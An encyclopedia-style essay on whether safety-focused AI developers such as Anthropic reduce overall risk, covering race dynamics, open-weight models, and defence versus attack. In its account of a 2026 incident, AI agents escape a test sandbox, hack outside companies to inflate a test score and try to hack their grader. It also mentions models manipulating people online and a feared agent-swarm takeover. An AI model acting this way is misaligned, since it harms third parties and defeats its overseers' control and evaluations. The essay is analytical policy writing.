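# Counterbalance theories of AI safety: whether safety-minded developers reduce the risk from careless or malicious ones

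## What the claim is and how one developer can change the risk from another

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence also warn that it could cause a catastrophe. Their usual defence is that other people would build it anyway, and that the world is safer if some of the builders are careful. Arguments of this kind are counterbalance theories of AI safety. They share the counterbalance claim that total risk from AI is lower because a safety-minded developer takes part in building it. A developer is any organisation that trains or adapts AI models. A safety-minded, or careful, developer accepts slower progress or lower revenue to reduce the risk from its models.

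The claim's main proponent is Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, its chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), recalls the reasoning behind its founding, which was that AI would be less dangerous overall if the company built carefully and set an example for the industry than if Anthropic did not exist. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values Anthropic wants its models to have, calls the company's position a "calculated bet". It says that if powerful AI is coming regardless, it is better to have safety-focused developers at the frontier than to leave it to developers who care less about safety.

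### The world with the careful developer and the world without it

Both statements compare the actual world with the same world without the careful developer. Nobody can observe that other world, so the claim is hard to test directly and easy to confuse with the weaker claim that the developer's own models are safer than others'. A developer might have the safest models in the industry and still raise the total risk, for instance by provoking its rivals into moving faster. A developer with fairly dangerous models could also lower the total risk if its good effect on everyone else outweighed the danger from those models.

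The value of starting a safety-minded developer depends a good deal on what the people behind it would have done otherwise. If Anthropic had never existed, its researchers and investors might have gone to OpenAI or Google and made those companies safer, faster, or both. Some might have gone to an organisation such as METR, which evaluates other companies' systems. So even if the counterbalance claim is true, the same people could have done more good elsewhere.

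The condition "if powerful AI is coming regardless" is also disputed. Dave Karpf (2026) rejects it in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, arguing that nothing about AI's future is inevitable because regulation shapes what companies find it worthwhile to build. Karpf adds that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive warns about. Even if powerful AI is certain to arrive, a careful developer may affect how soon it arrives and how many companies are racing when it does.

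### Developers, models and safeguards

General-purpose AI models learn from large amounts of data and can do many kinds of task, from writing software to answering biology questions. Frontier models are the most capable at a given time. The leading American developers are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Elon Musk's xAI, and OpenAI, whose founders meant it as a check on Google. All five signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026, a voluntary agreement on safety controls and audits. The main Chinese developers include DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, which both release open-weight models.

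A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. Most companies keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access to the models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the weights, so anyone can run and alter the model. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review by more than 100 experts, points out that nobody can withdraw such a model once it is released, and that users can more easily remove its protections and run it unmonitored. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by six months to a year. If that gap holds, an ability that a careful developer tightly restricts today will be available to anyone, without safeguards, in about a year.

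Safeguards are measures that stop a model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, filter inputs and outputs, and ban abusive users' accounts. A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which safeguards it must have in place if its models show certain dangerous abilities. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated such a framework in 2025. Most of these commitments remain voluntary.

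### Three dangers under one phrase

People who debate the counterbalance claim often use the phrase "misuse by other developers" to cover three dangers that call for different remedies.

A malicious developer builds or adapts AI to do harm or seize power. The claim's proponents usually have an authoritarian state in mind. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that not building the technology either deprives humanity of its benefits or "simply places AI in the hands of authoritarian powers". A criminal group that retrains an open-weight model to write malicious software would also be a malicious developer, and would spend much less than a state.

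A careless developer, by contrast, intends no harm but does little to prevent it. The typical danger is loss of control, in which an AI system causes harm by acting against the intentions of the people running it. Axios reported one such case, which OpenAI disclosed in July 2026, in *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. OpenAI's AI agents, models that carry out long tasks on their own, had escaped a locked testing environment, reached the internet and hacked into at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity test. Nobody at OpenAI had asked them to do this. Amodei acknowledges similar but less severe incidents across the industry, including at Anthropic, so the case does not by itself show that OpenAI is the careless developer of the theory and Anthropic the careful one.

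An outsider can also misuse a model that someone else trained. Misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, by its developer or anyone else, and an outsider can attempt it with a careful developer's model as well as a careless one's. In 2025, several developers added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues note that despite such safeguards, users can still sometimes obtain harmful answers by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps.

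The distinction matters because a remedy for one danger may do nothing about another. A free and effective safety technique is useful to a careless developer, but a malicious one has no reason to adopt it. If one company guards its model well, an outsider who wants to misuse it may switch to a model with weaker guards. This is called displacement, and where it is complete, the careful developer has reduced misuse of its own model without making anyone safer.

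### How a careful developer could lower the risk

The most direct route is defence. AI systems that can find flaws in software can help its owners repair them before an attack, whoever built the attacker's tools. Amodei expects AI to be among the best tools for defending against AI that others build carelessly or use maliciously. In a January 2026 essay quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he wrote of empowering "good" actors to keep "bad" ones in check. Defence is the only route that could work against a malicious developer without changing its behaviour or subjecting it to a law. It requires that defenders get a better system than attackers, or get it earlier, and that they act on what it finds. Attackers can use the same ability. In April 2026 Anthropic revealed that its unreleased Claude Mythos model could both find and exploit security flaws that had gone unnoticed in widely used software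 for nearly two decades.

A careful developer may also reduce the risk from careless ones if they copy its practices. For example, it might publish a method for testing or training models, or show that customers will accept a certain precaution. Copying won't necessarily reduce the risk, because people sometimes take more risk when something becomes safer, which is called risk compensation. A rival with a better way of controlling its models might use it to release stronger ones sooner.

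Anthropic also argues that this work has to happen inside a company that builds frontier models. *Core views on AI safety* (2023) says that many of the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level, and that some safety methods work only on large models. On this view, a research institute confined to small models would be studying the wrong thing. Frontier models are expensive, so the argument also requires the careful developer to succeed commercially. Askell and colleagues accept this openly, saying that revenue pays for research on frontier models and gives the company more influence over policy and industry norms.

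A developer can also change the risk through its lead, the gap in capability or time between the first developer and the next. A developer that is six months ahead can spend three months on testing and still release first, while one that is level with its rivals falls behind as soon as it pauses. The lead helps only if the developer is willing to use the extra time and has something useful to do with it. Amodei thinks a pause in 2023 would have achieved little because models then were too weak to reveal much about how powerful ones go wrong, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the danger.

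Finally, influence may lead to legislation. A successful developer can show legislators that a precaution is workable by adopting it. The aim is a common rule that binds every developer at once. More than 1,200 employees of AI companies signed a petition in July 2026 asking Washington to back an international framework for slowing development, arguing that competitive pressure stops any one company from slowing alone. Axios calls this a prisoner's dilemma, because everyone may be safer if all slow down together, but a company that slows alone risks losing to its competitors. A common rule removes that disadvantage for the developers it covers, but an American statute would not by itself cover a Chinese developer or a criminal with a downloaded model.

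### How it could raise the risk

A careful developer adds to the number of dangerous models in the world. Its models can slip out of control, and outsiders can misuse or steal them. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Joe Benton (2026) points to Anthropic models that manipulated people on the internet, and thinks the company has avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly through luck. This is an opinion, though an informed one, because Benton worked on safety at Anthropic until August 2026.

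The developer may also speed up its rivals. When it releases a strong new product, competitors see what is possible and lose customers, so they invest more and release sooner. At worst, this becomes a race to the bottom in which developers cut safety to keep up. Anthropic had recognised this danger by 2023, when it wrote that it must make every effort to avoid safety-motivated research that accelerates the deployment of dangerous technologies. Amodei now concedes that "being ahead also accelerates the field".

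Faster AI progress might also speed up safety research, so it isn't obvious that racing makes AI less safe. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that it does, using a simple model by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith. In this model, the capability frontier is how powerful the best systems are, and the safety range is how powerful a system people can handle safely. General AI research pushes the frontier outward, safety research extends the range, and risk evaluation tracks how close the two are. The danger begins when the frontier passes the edge of the range. Racing gives researchers less time with systems at each level of capability before the next level arrives. It also wastes much of their work, because an accurate warning does little good if the developer will continue regardless. The argument assumes that other things are equal, and AI systems that do safety research themselves would weaken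 it.

The remaining way a safety-minded developer can do harm is by making AI development look acceptable. If thoughtful people who fear AI are building it, the job may seem respectable to recruits and the danger manageable to lawmakers. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI research, wrote an open letter to his former students and colleagues, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He complains that each American company believes it must develop the technology first because it alone would use it morally. The companies cannot all be right. If all of them are careful, the careless rivals they used to justify the race don't exist, at least in America. If only one is careful, the others are using its argument to excuse what they do.

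### A worked example

The following numbers are an illustration. Nobody has measured these probabilities.

Suppose two careless developers each have a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that developers' failures are independent. The chance that both avoid one is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the total risk is 19%. If a careful developer with a 2% risk joins them and nothing else changes, the chance that all three avoid a catastrophe is 0.81 × 0.98, or about 0.794, and the total risk rises to 20.6%. To keep the total at 19%, the newcomer must lower each rival's risk from 10% to about 9.1%, since (1 − 0.091)² × 0.98 ≈ 0.81.

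| What the careful developer does | Risk from each rival | Its own risk | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays out | 10% | none | 19.0% |
| Joins, and nothing else changes | 10% | 2% | 20.6% |
| Joins, and makes each rival slightly safer | 9.1% | 2% | 19.0% |
| Joins, and makes each rival slightly more reckless | 11% | 2% | 22.4% |

The newcomer raises the total risk even though it is five times safer than its rivals. To offset this, it needs to reduce each rival's risk by only about one-eleventh, and the reduction needed shrinks as the number of rivals grows. With five careless developers, bringing each down to about 9.6% would be enough. The total stays about the same when the risk the newcomer removes from all the others together equals the risk it adds.

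The result is sensitive to the assumption that the careful developer's risk is 2%. If its true risk is 5%, each of the two rivals must come down to 7.7%. If it is no safer than the rivals were at the start, each of them must come down to 5.1%. In 2023 Anthropic described scenarios ranging from "optimistic" ones, in which existing techniques largely suffice, to "pessimistic" ones, in which safety is essentially unsolvable and nobody should build very advanced AI. In a pessimistic scenario, no amount of care could lower a developer's risk to 2%.

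The answer can reverse depending on what would have happened without the careful developer. If a third careless developer would have taken its place, the total risk would have been 27.1%, and the careful developer's arrival would have lowered the risk even if it influenced no one. The developers' risks may also not be independent, because developers use similar methods and may fail for the same reason. In that case, another developer adds less risk than the sum suggests.

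The example assumes that a catastrophe at one company is a catastrophe for everybody. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Li Gan, 2026), an economic model of the race, makes the same assumption. In the cases Gan calculates, adding developers raises the total risk, even when each developer slows its research in response. But Gan holds safety effort fixed, so the model leaves out any practices that a careful newcomer might pass on.

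Most of the disagreement about the counterbalance claim is over which of these numbers a careful developer can move, and in which direction:

- Some expect well-meant AI systems to hold harmful ones in check, so that other people's models do less damage even if those people never change their ways.
- Supporters of a race to the top, competition in which one developer's safety practices push others to match them, expect the rivals themselves to become safer.
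- Critics who think a careful developer adds to the race expect the rivals' risk to rise.
- Bengio doubts the low figure for the careful developer, holding that no company is prepared to build AI safely. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job, and hardly argues for it.
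- Gan finds that one developer's restraint achieves much less than a common rule.

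## The view that well-meant AI systems will hold harmful ones in check

The idea that good AI systems will contain bad ones is the oldest form of the counterbalance claim, and OpenAI's founders used it to justify starting the organisation. In May 2015 Sam Altman, then head of the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If AI was coming anyway, he wrote, "it seems like it would be good for someone other than Google" to build it first. The message appears in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, a collection of emails made public through the two men's later lawsuit and OpenAI's own posts.

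OpenAI opened in December 2015 as a non-profit research company. MIT Technology Review's *A Billion-Dollar Effort to Make a Kinder AI* (2015) lists Musk, Altman and the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel among its backers.

### OpenAI's case for many AI systems

Altman and Musk explained their reasoning that month to the journalist Steven Levy. Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), a critical essay by the blogger Scott Alexander, quotes the interview at length. Levy asked whether OpenAI would empower a "Dr. Evil" by giving its technology to everyone. Altman replied that most people are good and that their greater collective force keeps humanity's Dr. Evils in check. He expected the same of AI, with many systems working to stop the occasional bad actor. He feared a single system vastly more powerful than any other, because nothing could counteract it if it went wrong or Dr. Evil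 got hold of it.

In 2015 Google looked like the probable owner of such a system. A rival that kept its work secret would have been some check on Google, but only two companies would have had the technology. Publishing the research would let thousands of people build on it. *Elon Musk and the founding of OpenAI* (Greenspun, 2023) describes the founders choosing a large number of competing systems as a source of checks and balances. Altman told Levy that anything the group developed would be available to everyone.

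OpenAI's formal commitment was more cautious. In *Introducing OpenAI*, Brockman and Sutskever (2015) wanted AI to be as widely distributed "as is possible safely". OpenAI also said on an early web page that it expected to have formal processes for keeping some technologies private when there were safety concerns.

This version of the counterbalance claim can hold even if a developer's rivals don't change, but only if most of the people who receive the technology mean well and can stop those who don't.

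### LeCun's "good AI against your bad AI"

Yann LeCun, one of the inventors of modern neural networks and then Meta's chief AI scientist, gave a fuller version of this view on the Lex Fridman Podcast in March 2024. Bad people will do bad things, he said, but they won't have better technology than good people, so "it's going to be my good AI against your bad AI". His example was a system that Vladimir Putin's government might build to manipulate American voters. He said it would never reach voters directly, because by then everyone would use a personal AI assistant to deal with the digital world. The assistant would be at least as clever as the propaganda system and would discard its messages as an email filter discards spam. LeCun also expects "smart AI police" to deal with any AI system that escapes its owner's control.

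Altman argues mainly that the good outnumber the bad. LeCun puts more weight on resources and speed. He assumes that defenders will have systems as good as the attackers', and that nobody will get far ahead, because AI improves gradually and knowledge of each advance spreads quickly. Others reproduced AlphaGo, the Google program that beat the best human players at the board game Go, within three months. LeCun therefore rejects the comparison with nuclear weapons, because it mattered greatly which country built those first. He regards the concentration of AI in a few companies as a much bigger danger than terrorists' use of open models.

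The spam example favours the defence in two ways. The filter stands between the attacker and the victim, and its mistakes do little harm, so a filter that lets through one message in a thousand is still a good one. Neither condition holds for every kind of attack.

### Speed, control and shared flaws

In an essay published within a week of OpenAI's launch, Alexander argued that the founders had worried about the wrong villain. Asking what Dr. Evil would do with a superhuman AI assumes that Dr. Evil could control it, and Alexander thought nobody could count on that. He described a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who is careless rather than malicious. Dr. Amoral just wants to finish first, and is faster because he skips the tests. Dr. Good can win only with a head start, perhaps because the best researchers have joined the careful team.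 If Dr. Good publishes everything, that head start is lost, because Dr. Amoral can download the work and run it while Dr. Good is still testing. The least careful developer in the world then determines how soon the AI is run.

How much this matters depends on how quickly AI improves. In a hard takeoff, a system goes from well below human ability to far above it in a very short time, a month in Alexander's example. Giving everyone an AI would then do little good, because people would lose control of AI very soon after the first useful systems appeared. Alexander accepted that openness helps if progress is slow and control is easy, since it stops one owner from gaining too much power. He thought governments could deal with most of that danger anyway, as they had dealt with monopolies.

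In a private email quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever accepted that if there were a hard takeoff and safe AI were harder to build than unsafe AI, open-sourcing everything would help someone unscrupulous who had enough hardware. He expected OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to its goal. In the meantime he favoured sharing everything "for recruitment purposes", a much weaker reason than the one Altman gave Levy.

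Others disputed Alexander's premises. In *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* (2016), the computer scientist Bill Hibbard replied that it also matters how much computing the first human-level AI needs. If it needs a very large amount, publishing a design helps only those who can afford the machines. That would exclude most individuals, though not a careless company or a hostile state. LeCun denies that there will be any takeoff. He expects engineers to make AI safe as they made jet engines reliable, through decades of small corrections.

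So far, AI progress has looked more like the gradual improvement LeCun described than a jump within a month, and open-weight models have stayed fairly close behind the best closed ones. But gradual progress doesn't guarantee control. When OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment in 2026, no malicious actor was involved, and the outside companies they hacked had no defensive AI to stop them in time.

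In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017) questions the hope that if one AI system went wrong, the others would restrain it. He argues that a large number of systems need not act in humans' interests, just as competition among many members of our own species did not protect the other human species. Systems built from the same published design may also share a flaw, so those meant to restrain a faulty system could fail in the same way. Openness makes such copying easier but also brings in more developers, so Bostrom considers its overall effect on diversity uncertain.

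He adds that a balance of this kind leaves no developer with the lead it would need to pause and finish a control method.

Bostrom describes a world in which AI systems might hold one another in check. They would have different goals, none could seize power alone or in a coalition, and they would compete to serve people as companies compete for customers. He doubts this would last without a state strong enough to enforce the law on the AI systems. Otherwise, people might resemble the small principalities of seventeenth-century Europe, which could hope for security only by siding with a stronger power.

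### When attack is cheaper than defence

None of this shows whether a good AI could stop an equally capable bad one. The central objection to the view is that having more good AIs than bad ones does not protect people if attack takes far fewer resources than defence.

When a widely used program has a flaw, the company that maintains it can write one patch and send it over the internet to every copy, sometimes within a day. A better AI system speeds up that work, which gives the defender a direct advantage. Some delays remain (a hospital may run old software for years), but most victims of an attack can restore their files and carry on.

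An engineered pathogen is harder to stop. Defenders must notice the outbreak, design a vaccine, test it on people, manufacture billions of doses and distribute them while the infection spreads without further effort from the attacker. AI can help most with design, which is already quick. Moderna designed its Covid-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genome being published in January 2020, but American regulators did not authorise it until December. Even a defender with much better AI than the attacker's would still face most of that delay.

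Outnumbering malicious users is not enough by itself to prevent a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that 1,000 people a year try to cause serious harm with AI, and that defenders have an independent 99.9% chance of stopping each attempt. The chance that all the attempts fail is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, so at least one would succeed in most years. That would be an excellent record against theft of customer databases, but a disastrous one if each success caused a pandemic. To reduce the yearly chance of a success to 1%, defenders would have to stop about 99.999% of attempts. Another million well-meaning people with AI systems would help only if they raised that percentage.

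Bostrom's *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019) develops the point into a general theory. The hypothesis is that at some level of technology the devastation of civilisation becomes extremely likely, unless the world acquires much stronger policing and global governance than it has now. Devastation here means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of global output for over a decade. Bostrom imagines that physicists in the 1930s had found a way to set off a nuclear explosion with a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery. Nearly everyone would have refused to do it, but cities would still have been destroyed, because any large population contains a few people, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", who would use such a weapon even if they suffered greatly for it.

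Two of Bostrom's variations show that the outcome depends on how much harm a single successful attack can do. In one, a team of five semi-skilled people needs a year to build a single small nuclear device. Terrorism would become more dangerous, but the great majority of cities would probably escape. In the other, the same kind of team needs a year to make a biological agent that kills billions when released at a single point. Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably last only a few years in that world, although the attackers are no more numerous or skilled than in the first case and the good majority is just as large.

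Reducing the number of attackers doesn't help much either. Bostrom estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual, the people who would devastate civilisation if they could, might cut this kind of risk by only 5% or 10%. Nobody knows whether it would take one, a thousand or a million determined users of a new weapon to devastate civilisation, so he treats each factor of ten as about equally likely. On a logarithmic scale, halving the number of users is a change of only about 0.3 of a factor of ten, which is about 5% of the range if the uncertainty spans six factors of ten and 10% if it spans three.

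Bostrom considers the hypothesis an open question, but thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. The economist Robin Hanson is more sceptical. He says on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he has yet to see data showing that small groups are becoming able to do more damage, whether with germs, bombs or computer hacking. He also warns against basing policy on extreme and very unlikely cases. The lack of a trend is a good reason to doubt that the world is already vulnerable in Bostrom's sense. It is a weaker reason to dismiss the danger from a weapon that doesn't exist yet, since a single use could do most of the damage before the threat appeared in any data.

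### Speeding up defence

If the balance between attack and defence is the problem, people could try to change it. Bostrom's principle of differential technological development is to slow dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. This can help even if people eventually invent everything that is possible, because the order in which they invent it matters. For example, a vaccine platform is much more useful if it exists before an engineered virus appears.

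Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, made a related proposal in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He called it "d/acc", where "d" stands for "defensive", among other things, and "acc" for "acceleration". Buterin wants people to choose which technologies to accelerate, favouring those that make defence easier than attack. His examples include cleaner indoor air, early detection of disease and more secure software. He also prefers defences that don't depend on a powerful central authority.

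Buterin's position is more modest than LeCun's because it doesn't require good people to have the best AI, or people to agree on who the good ones are. An air filter protects everyone in the room against many airborne germs, whoever released them. But he assumes that people can tell defensive technologies from offensive ones and will pay for them before the threat arrives. The distinction is easier to draw for air filters than for a general-purpose AI model, which attackers and defenders can both use to look for software flaws. His proposal therefore supports a company that makes germ detectors more clearly than one that trains frontier models.

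Bostrom also points out that technologies come in connected groups, so work on a protective one may bring a dangerous one closer. He adds that giving defence a head start is not a permanent solution if the protective technology remains much harder to develop than the weapon.

### The conditions the view needs

Good AI systems can hold bad ones in check only if defenders' systems are at least as capable as attackers'. Defenders' systems must be considerably better where attack takes fewer resources than defense. This gives a careful developer a reason to stay at the frontier and to help those who protect software or public health.

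Defenders also need access before attackers get it. OpenAI's original policy worked against the company's argument, because publishing a model gives it to both sides on the same day. A developer can give defenders a head start only by keeping the model from other people for a while, which brings back some of the concentration of power that Altman and LeCun wanted to avoid. The head start also ends when open-weight models catch up. As a compromise, *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes a tiered system for open-weight models, in which developers release each model more or less openly according to its assessed risk and demonstrated safety.

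The defence must then reach the people at risk before the time runs out, and a developer has little control over this. It can find a thousand software flaws in a month, but the owners of the software still have to install the patches. A new vaccine has to be tested in trials and manufactured.

The last condition is that no single attack is decisive. Good systems can repair damage and learn from an attack only if enough of society survives it. If one attack could kill billions, defenders have to prevent it, either by keeping the means from every possible attacker or by catching each attacker in time. Bostrom argues that one actor becoming more cautious would do "basically nothing" about a weapon that any small group could make. To show how far prevention might have to go, he imagines a "High-tech Panopticon" in which everyone wears cameras and microphones around the neck and AI checks the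 recordings for signs of an attack.

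## The view that a careful developer at the front makes the others safer

Anthropic's founders hoped to do more than contain bad AI systems with good ones, which wouldn't require the people behind the bad ones to change. They thought that a careful company near the front of the industry could change how its rivals build, and could use any lead it had to take precautions that a company under more pressure would skip. Supporters usually make both arguments together, but either can fail without the other, because a developer can influence its rivals without being ahead of them and can use a long lead for safety even if nobody copies it.

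### The founding argument

Anthropic's founders had worked at OpenAI, and they started their own company in 2021. They gave the core of their argument in *Core views on AI safety* in 2023, and Amodei has since filled in the rest. It has four premises:

- Someone will build powerful AI whether or not careful people take part.
- Research on making AI safe needs frontier models.
- A developer must be commercially strong to pay for those models and to influence others.
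- The practices of a strong developer become what customers, staff and regulators expect of every developer.

In 2023 Anthropic forecast powerful AI because models had improved fairly predictably as developers trained them with more computing power. Any company with enough money could do the same. In January 2026 Amodei held that slowing or stopping AI was fundamentally impossible, because autocracies would carry on if democracies slowed, as Puel (2026) recounts in *Dario Amodei appelle à ralentir le développement de l’IA (texte intégral)*. By September he was asking the whole industry to slow down. He still thinks powerful AI is coming, but he now treats its speed as something people can choose. If they can, a leading developer may be partly responsible for that speed.

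Anthropic became a developer instead of a research institute mainly because it needed frontier models for safety research. Some safety methods, for example, use one model to criticise another's answers, and a weak model misses the mistakes. Amodei compares studying alignment, the problem of making AI systems behave as their developers intend, on the models of 2023 to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. His comparison weakens the argument as applied to Anthropic's early years, since it implies that researchers could learn little about deception or loss of control from the models the company was building then.

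Researchers can also sometimes study frontier models without building them. Amodei wants every frontier developer to give outside evaluators roughly the access that employees have. If that works, METR's staff could examine the strongest models without METR training one. They would still depend on a developer for access, and they couldn't test a different way of training the model unless the developer agreed to pay for it.

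Commercial strength matters partly because training is expensive, but Amodei also wants Anthropic to show that a company can be careful and still make money. He describes this as a "middle way" between refusing to build AI and building it recklessly. If Anthropic had been careful and gone bankrupt, its competitors would have drawn the opposite lesson. OpenAI reasoned similarly in its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles published while Amodei worked there. OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge to have a real effect on how AI changes society, because advocacy alone would not be enough.

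A developer that relies on revenue to fund safety research is also under pressure to keep making its models more capable, because customers pay mainly for what a model can do.

### How the race to the top is supposed to work

In his November essay, Amodei describes several ways a race to the top could happen. Other companies can adopt safety techniques once Anthropic publishes them. Responsible practices attract talented people, which pushes competitors to adopt similar practices. Detailed public reports on risk help society oversee the industry.

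His fullest example is recruitment. He says many of the people who join Anthropic do so because of some responsible practice X. When they accept the job, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. After a few candidates have done this, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in X. He has sometimes seen a similar effect with customers and the media, and thinks people underestimate such pressures because nobody coordinates them.

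The mechanism is plausible, since good AI researchers are scarce and employers want to know what attracts them. But Amodei's account is the only evidence for it here, and he names neither the practices nor the companies. Mowshowitz likes the idea but sees a possible flaw. Anthropic looks for people who fit its culture, so candidates have a reason to praise an Anthropic practice whether or not they care about it, and a competitor may then overestimate how much it matters to recruits. The competitor may still adopt the practice because of that mistake, but it may drop it on discovering that recruits care more about pay.

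A more public example came in September 2026, when Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting outside evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised the same within a day, replying in a post that this was "a great idea, and we will do the same" (quoted in Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Altman added that slowing the frontier had been a primary topic at OpenAI for weeks, so Anthropic's example may have prompted OpenAI's decision or merely preceded it. Anthropic also claims that the safety framework it published in September 2023 was the first. More than 16 companies later committed to having one.

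Pressure of this kind works best on practices that outsiders can see. A job candidate can find out whether a company publishes risk reports, but probably not whether it cut short a test last month. The pressure also works best on companies that compete for the same people and customers, such as OpenAI and Google. A Chinese developer that recruits at home and sells to Chinese firms has much less reason to care why someone in San Francisco chose Anthropic, and a criminal group has no reason to care.

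People disagree about what "race to the top" means. *Dario's Weird Race to the Top* (2026), a sympathetic essay, presents it as a plan for a company concerned with safety to build the most powerful AI first so that it can set the norms. For Amodei, it means showing that responsible practices are possible and using market pressure to spread them. He rejects the idea that it means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI.

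He does accept that the method works better for the leading company, which has more influence on the others. In a footnote he adds that it still works "to some extent" from further back, but he doesn't estimate how much weaker it is there. That matters a great deal because if the second-placed developer had four-fifths of the leader's influence, going all out for first place would gain little extra safety. Mowshowitz points to the admission that the method works better for the leader, and he also doubts that the practices at Anthropic's "top" are good enough to justify a faster race.

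### Why Amodei wants to slow down but not stop

At the start of 2026, Amodei wanted democracies to move fast enough to outpace autocracies but carefully enough to avoid catastrophe, as Semafor summarised his position. By September, two developments had persuaded him that the industry needed to slow down and take more care.

One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI models do a growing share of the work of building the next generation. Amodei wrote that this had made progress drastically faster since about the summer, and could exceed people's ability to understand and control the results. The other was the escape of OpenAI's agents, which had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. He was struck by how the agents behaved as a group. Some sacrificed themselves so that the others could succeed, and they tried to hack the program grading them. He feared that within six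 to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same faults could take over the internet through a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Amodei's remedy is "pacing". Companies would go on training models, but would take enough time to align and safeguard each one, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He proposed three steps: evaluators inside every frontier developer, agreement among democratic countries and their companies on safety standards and the rate of progress, and an attempt to coordinate with authoritarian governments. The evaluators were the only step Anthropic could commit to alone. In arguing for them, Amodei admits that although the company's own risk reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit". Ball (2026) singles out this line in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to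 Understand His Models*. In November Amodei added an outline for legislation.

Amodei continued to reject a general pause, which he called "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave three reasons: democracies must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first, AI will bring great benefits, and he believes people can build it safely. The first is an objection to stopping alone, so it would be much weaker if China stopped too. The other two would apply even to a pause that everyone joined.

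Six days later, on 6 December, he sounded more open to a pause. He wrote that American companies should not pause unless China did, according to AsiaOne's *Anthropic CEO says US should only pause AI development if China does* (2026). He put the chances of China joining a global pause at "very low", but added that "we should try". That is hard to reconcile with his earlier statement that a pause was undesirable, unless he now thinks the extra time for safety work would be worth the delay in AI's benefits.

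Amodei also says Anthropic would stop "if we ever came to believe differently" about whether AI can be built safely. He names no test result that would change the company's mind, and no outsider who would judge it. In 2023 Anthropic was somewhat more specific. It wrote that if the evidence pointed to a world where safety was close to unsolvable, its job would be to sound the alarm, and the right response might include halting AI progress while researchers worked on the problem. It warned that the signs might be sudden and hard to spot, so the company should act as if it might be in such a world until it had enough evidence that it wasn't. Amodei's 2026 wording seems to reverse the burden of proof, so that development continues until Anthropic is convinced it is unsafe.

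The promise is also hard to reconcile with the founding argument that a careful developer that leaves the frontier abandons it to careless ones. That would be just as true if Anthropic decided that nobody could build AI safely. The company could reply that a leading developer's decision to stop would be the strongest warning it could give. But then stopping earlier might also have had some value as a warning.

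### Holding a lead and spending it

Anthropic's first Claude model is a small-scale example of a developer using a lead for safety. Anthropic trained the model in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research, and held back a public release until the gap with other companies' public models had narrowed.

In its Charter, OpenAI made a more radical promise. If a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence (AI that outperforms people at most economically valuable work) before OpenAI did, OpenAI would "stop competing with and start assisting this project". A typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years. OpenAI was worried that the last stage of development would become a race with no time for safety. If the second-placed developer kept such a promise, the leader would gain its researchers and computers, and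 would only need to hurry if the third-placed developer was close behind.

The promise in OpenAI's Charter bound only OpenAI and let it decide who deserved its help. Two equally advanced developers might both have a better-than-even chance of building AGI within two years, and each could expect the other to give way. The clause also required the weaker company to trust the stronger one when the stakes were highest. Anthropic's founders left OpenAI to start a competitor less than three years after the Charter appeared, so such trust was scarce even among former colleagues.

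Holden Karnofsky's *How might we align transformative AI if it's developed very soon?* (2022) explored what a well-meaning company could do with a short head start, without assuming that it would succeed. Karnofsky was then co-chief executive of the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, and he later joined Anthropic, whose president, Daniela Amodei, is his wife. He imagined a company called Magma that could build world-changing AI within a year. Magma would have more than six months, but less than two years, before anyone else was likely to deploy a similar system. It would use that time to test and retrain its models, and to have them help with safety research. In a companion essay on deployment, Magma also sought deals with its competitors, from sharing information to merging. This resembles the Charter's promise, except that the leader proposes the deal.

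In September, Amodei applied the same reasoning to countries, in a passage that *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) quotes and criticises. Amodei argues that democracies can slow down only by the length of their lead over projects linked to the Chinese Communist Party. If they slow down by more, those projects will pull ahead, take the risks that American companies are trying to avoid, and perhaps give China military dominance through weapons such as AI-driven drones.

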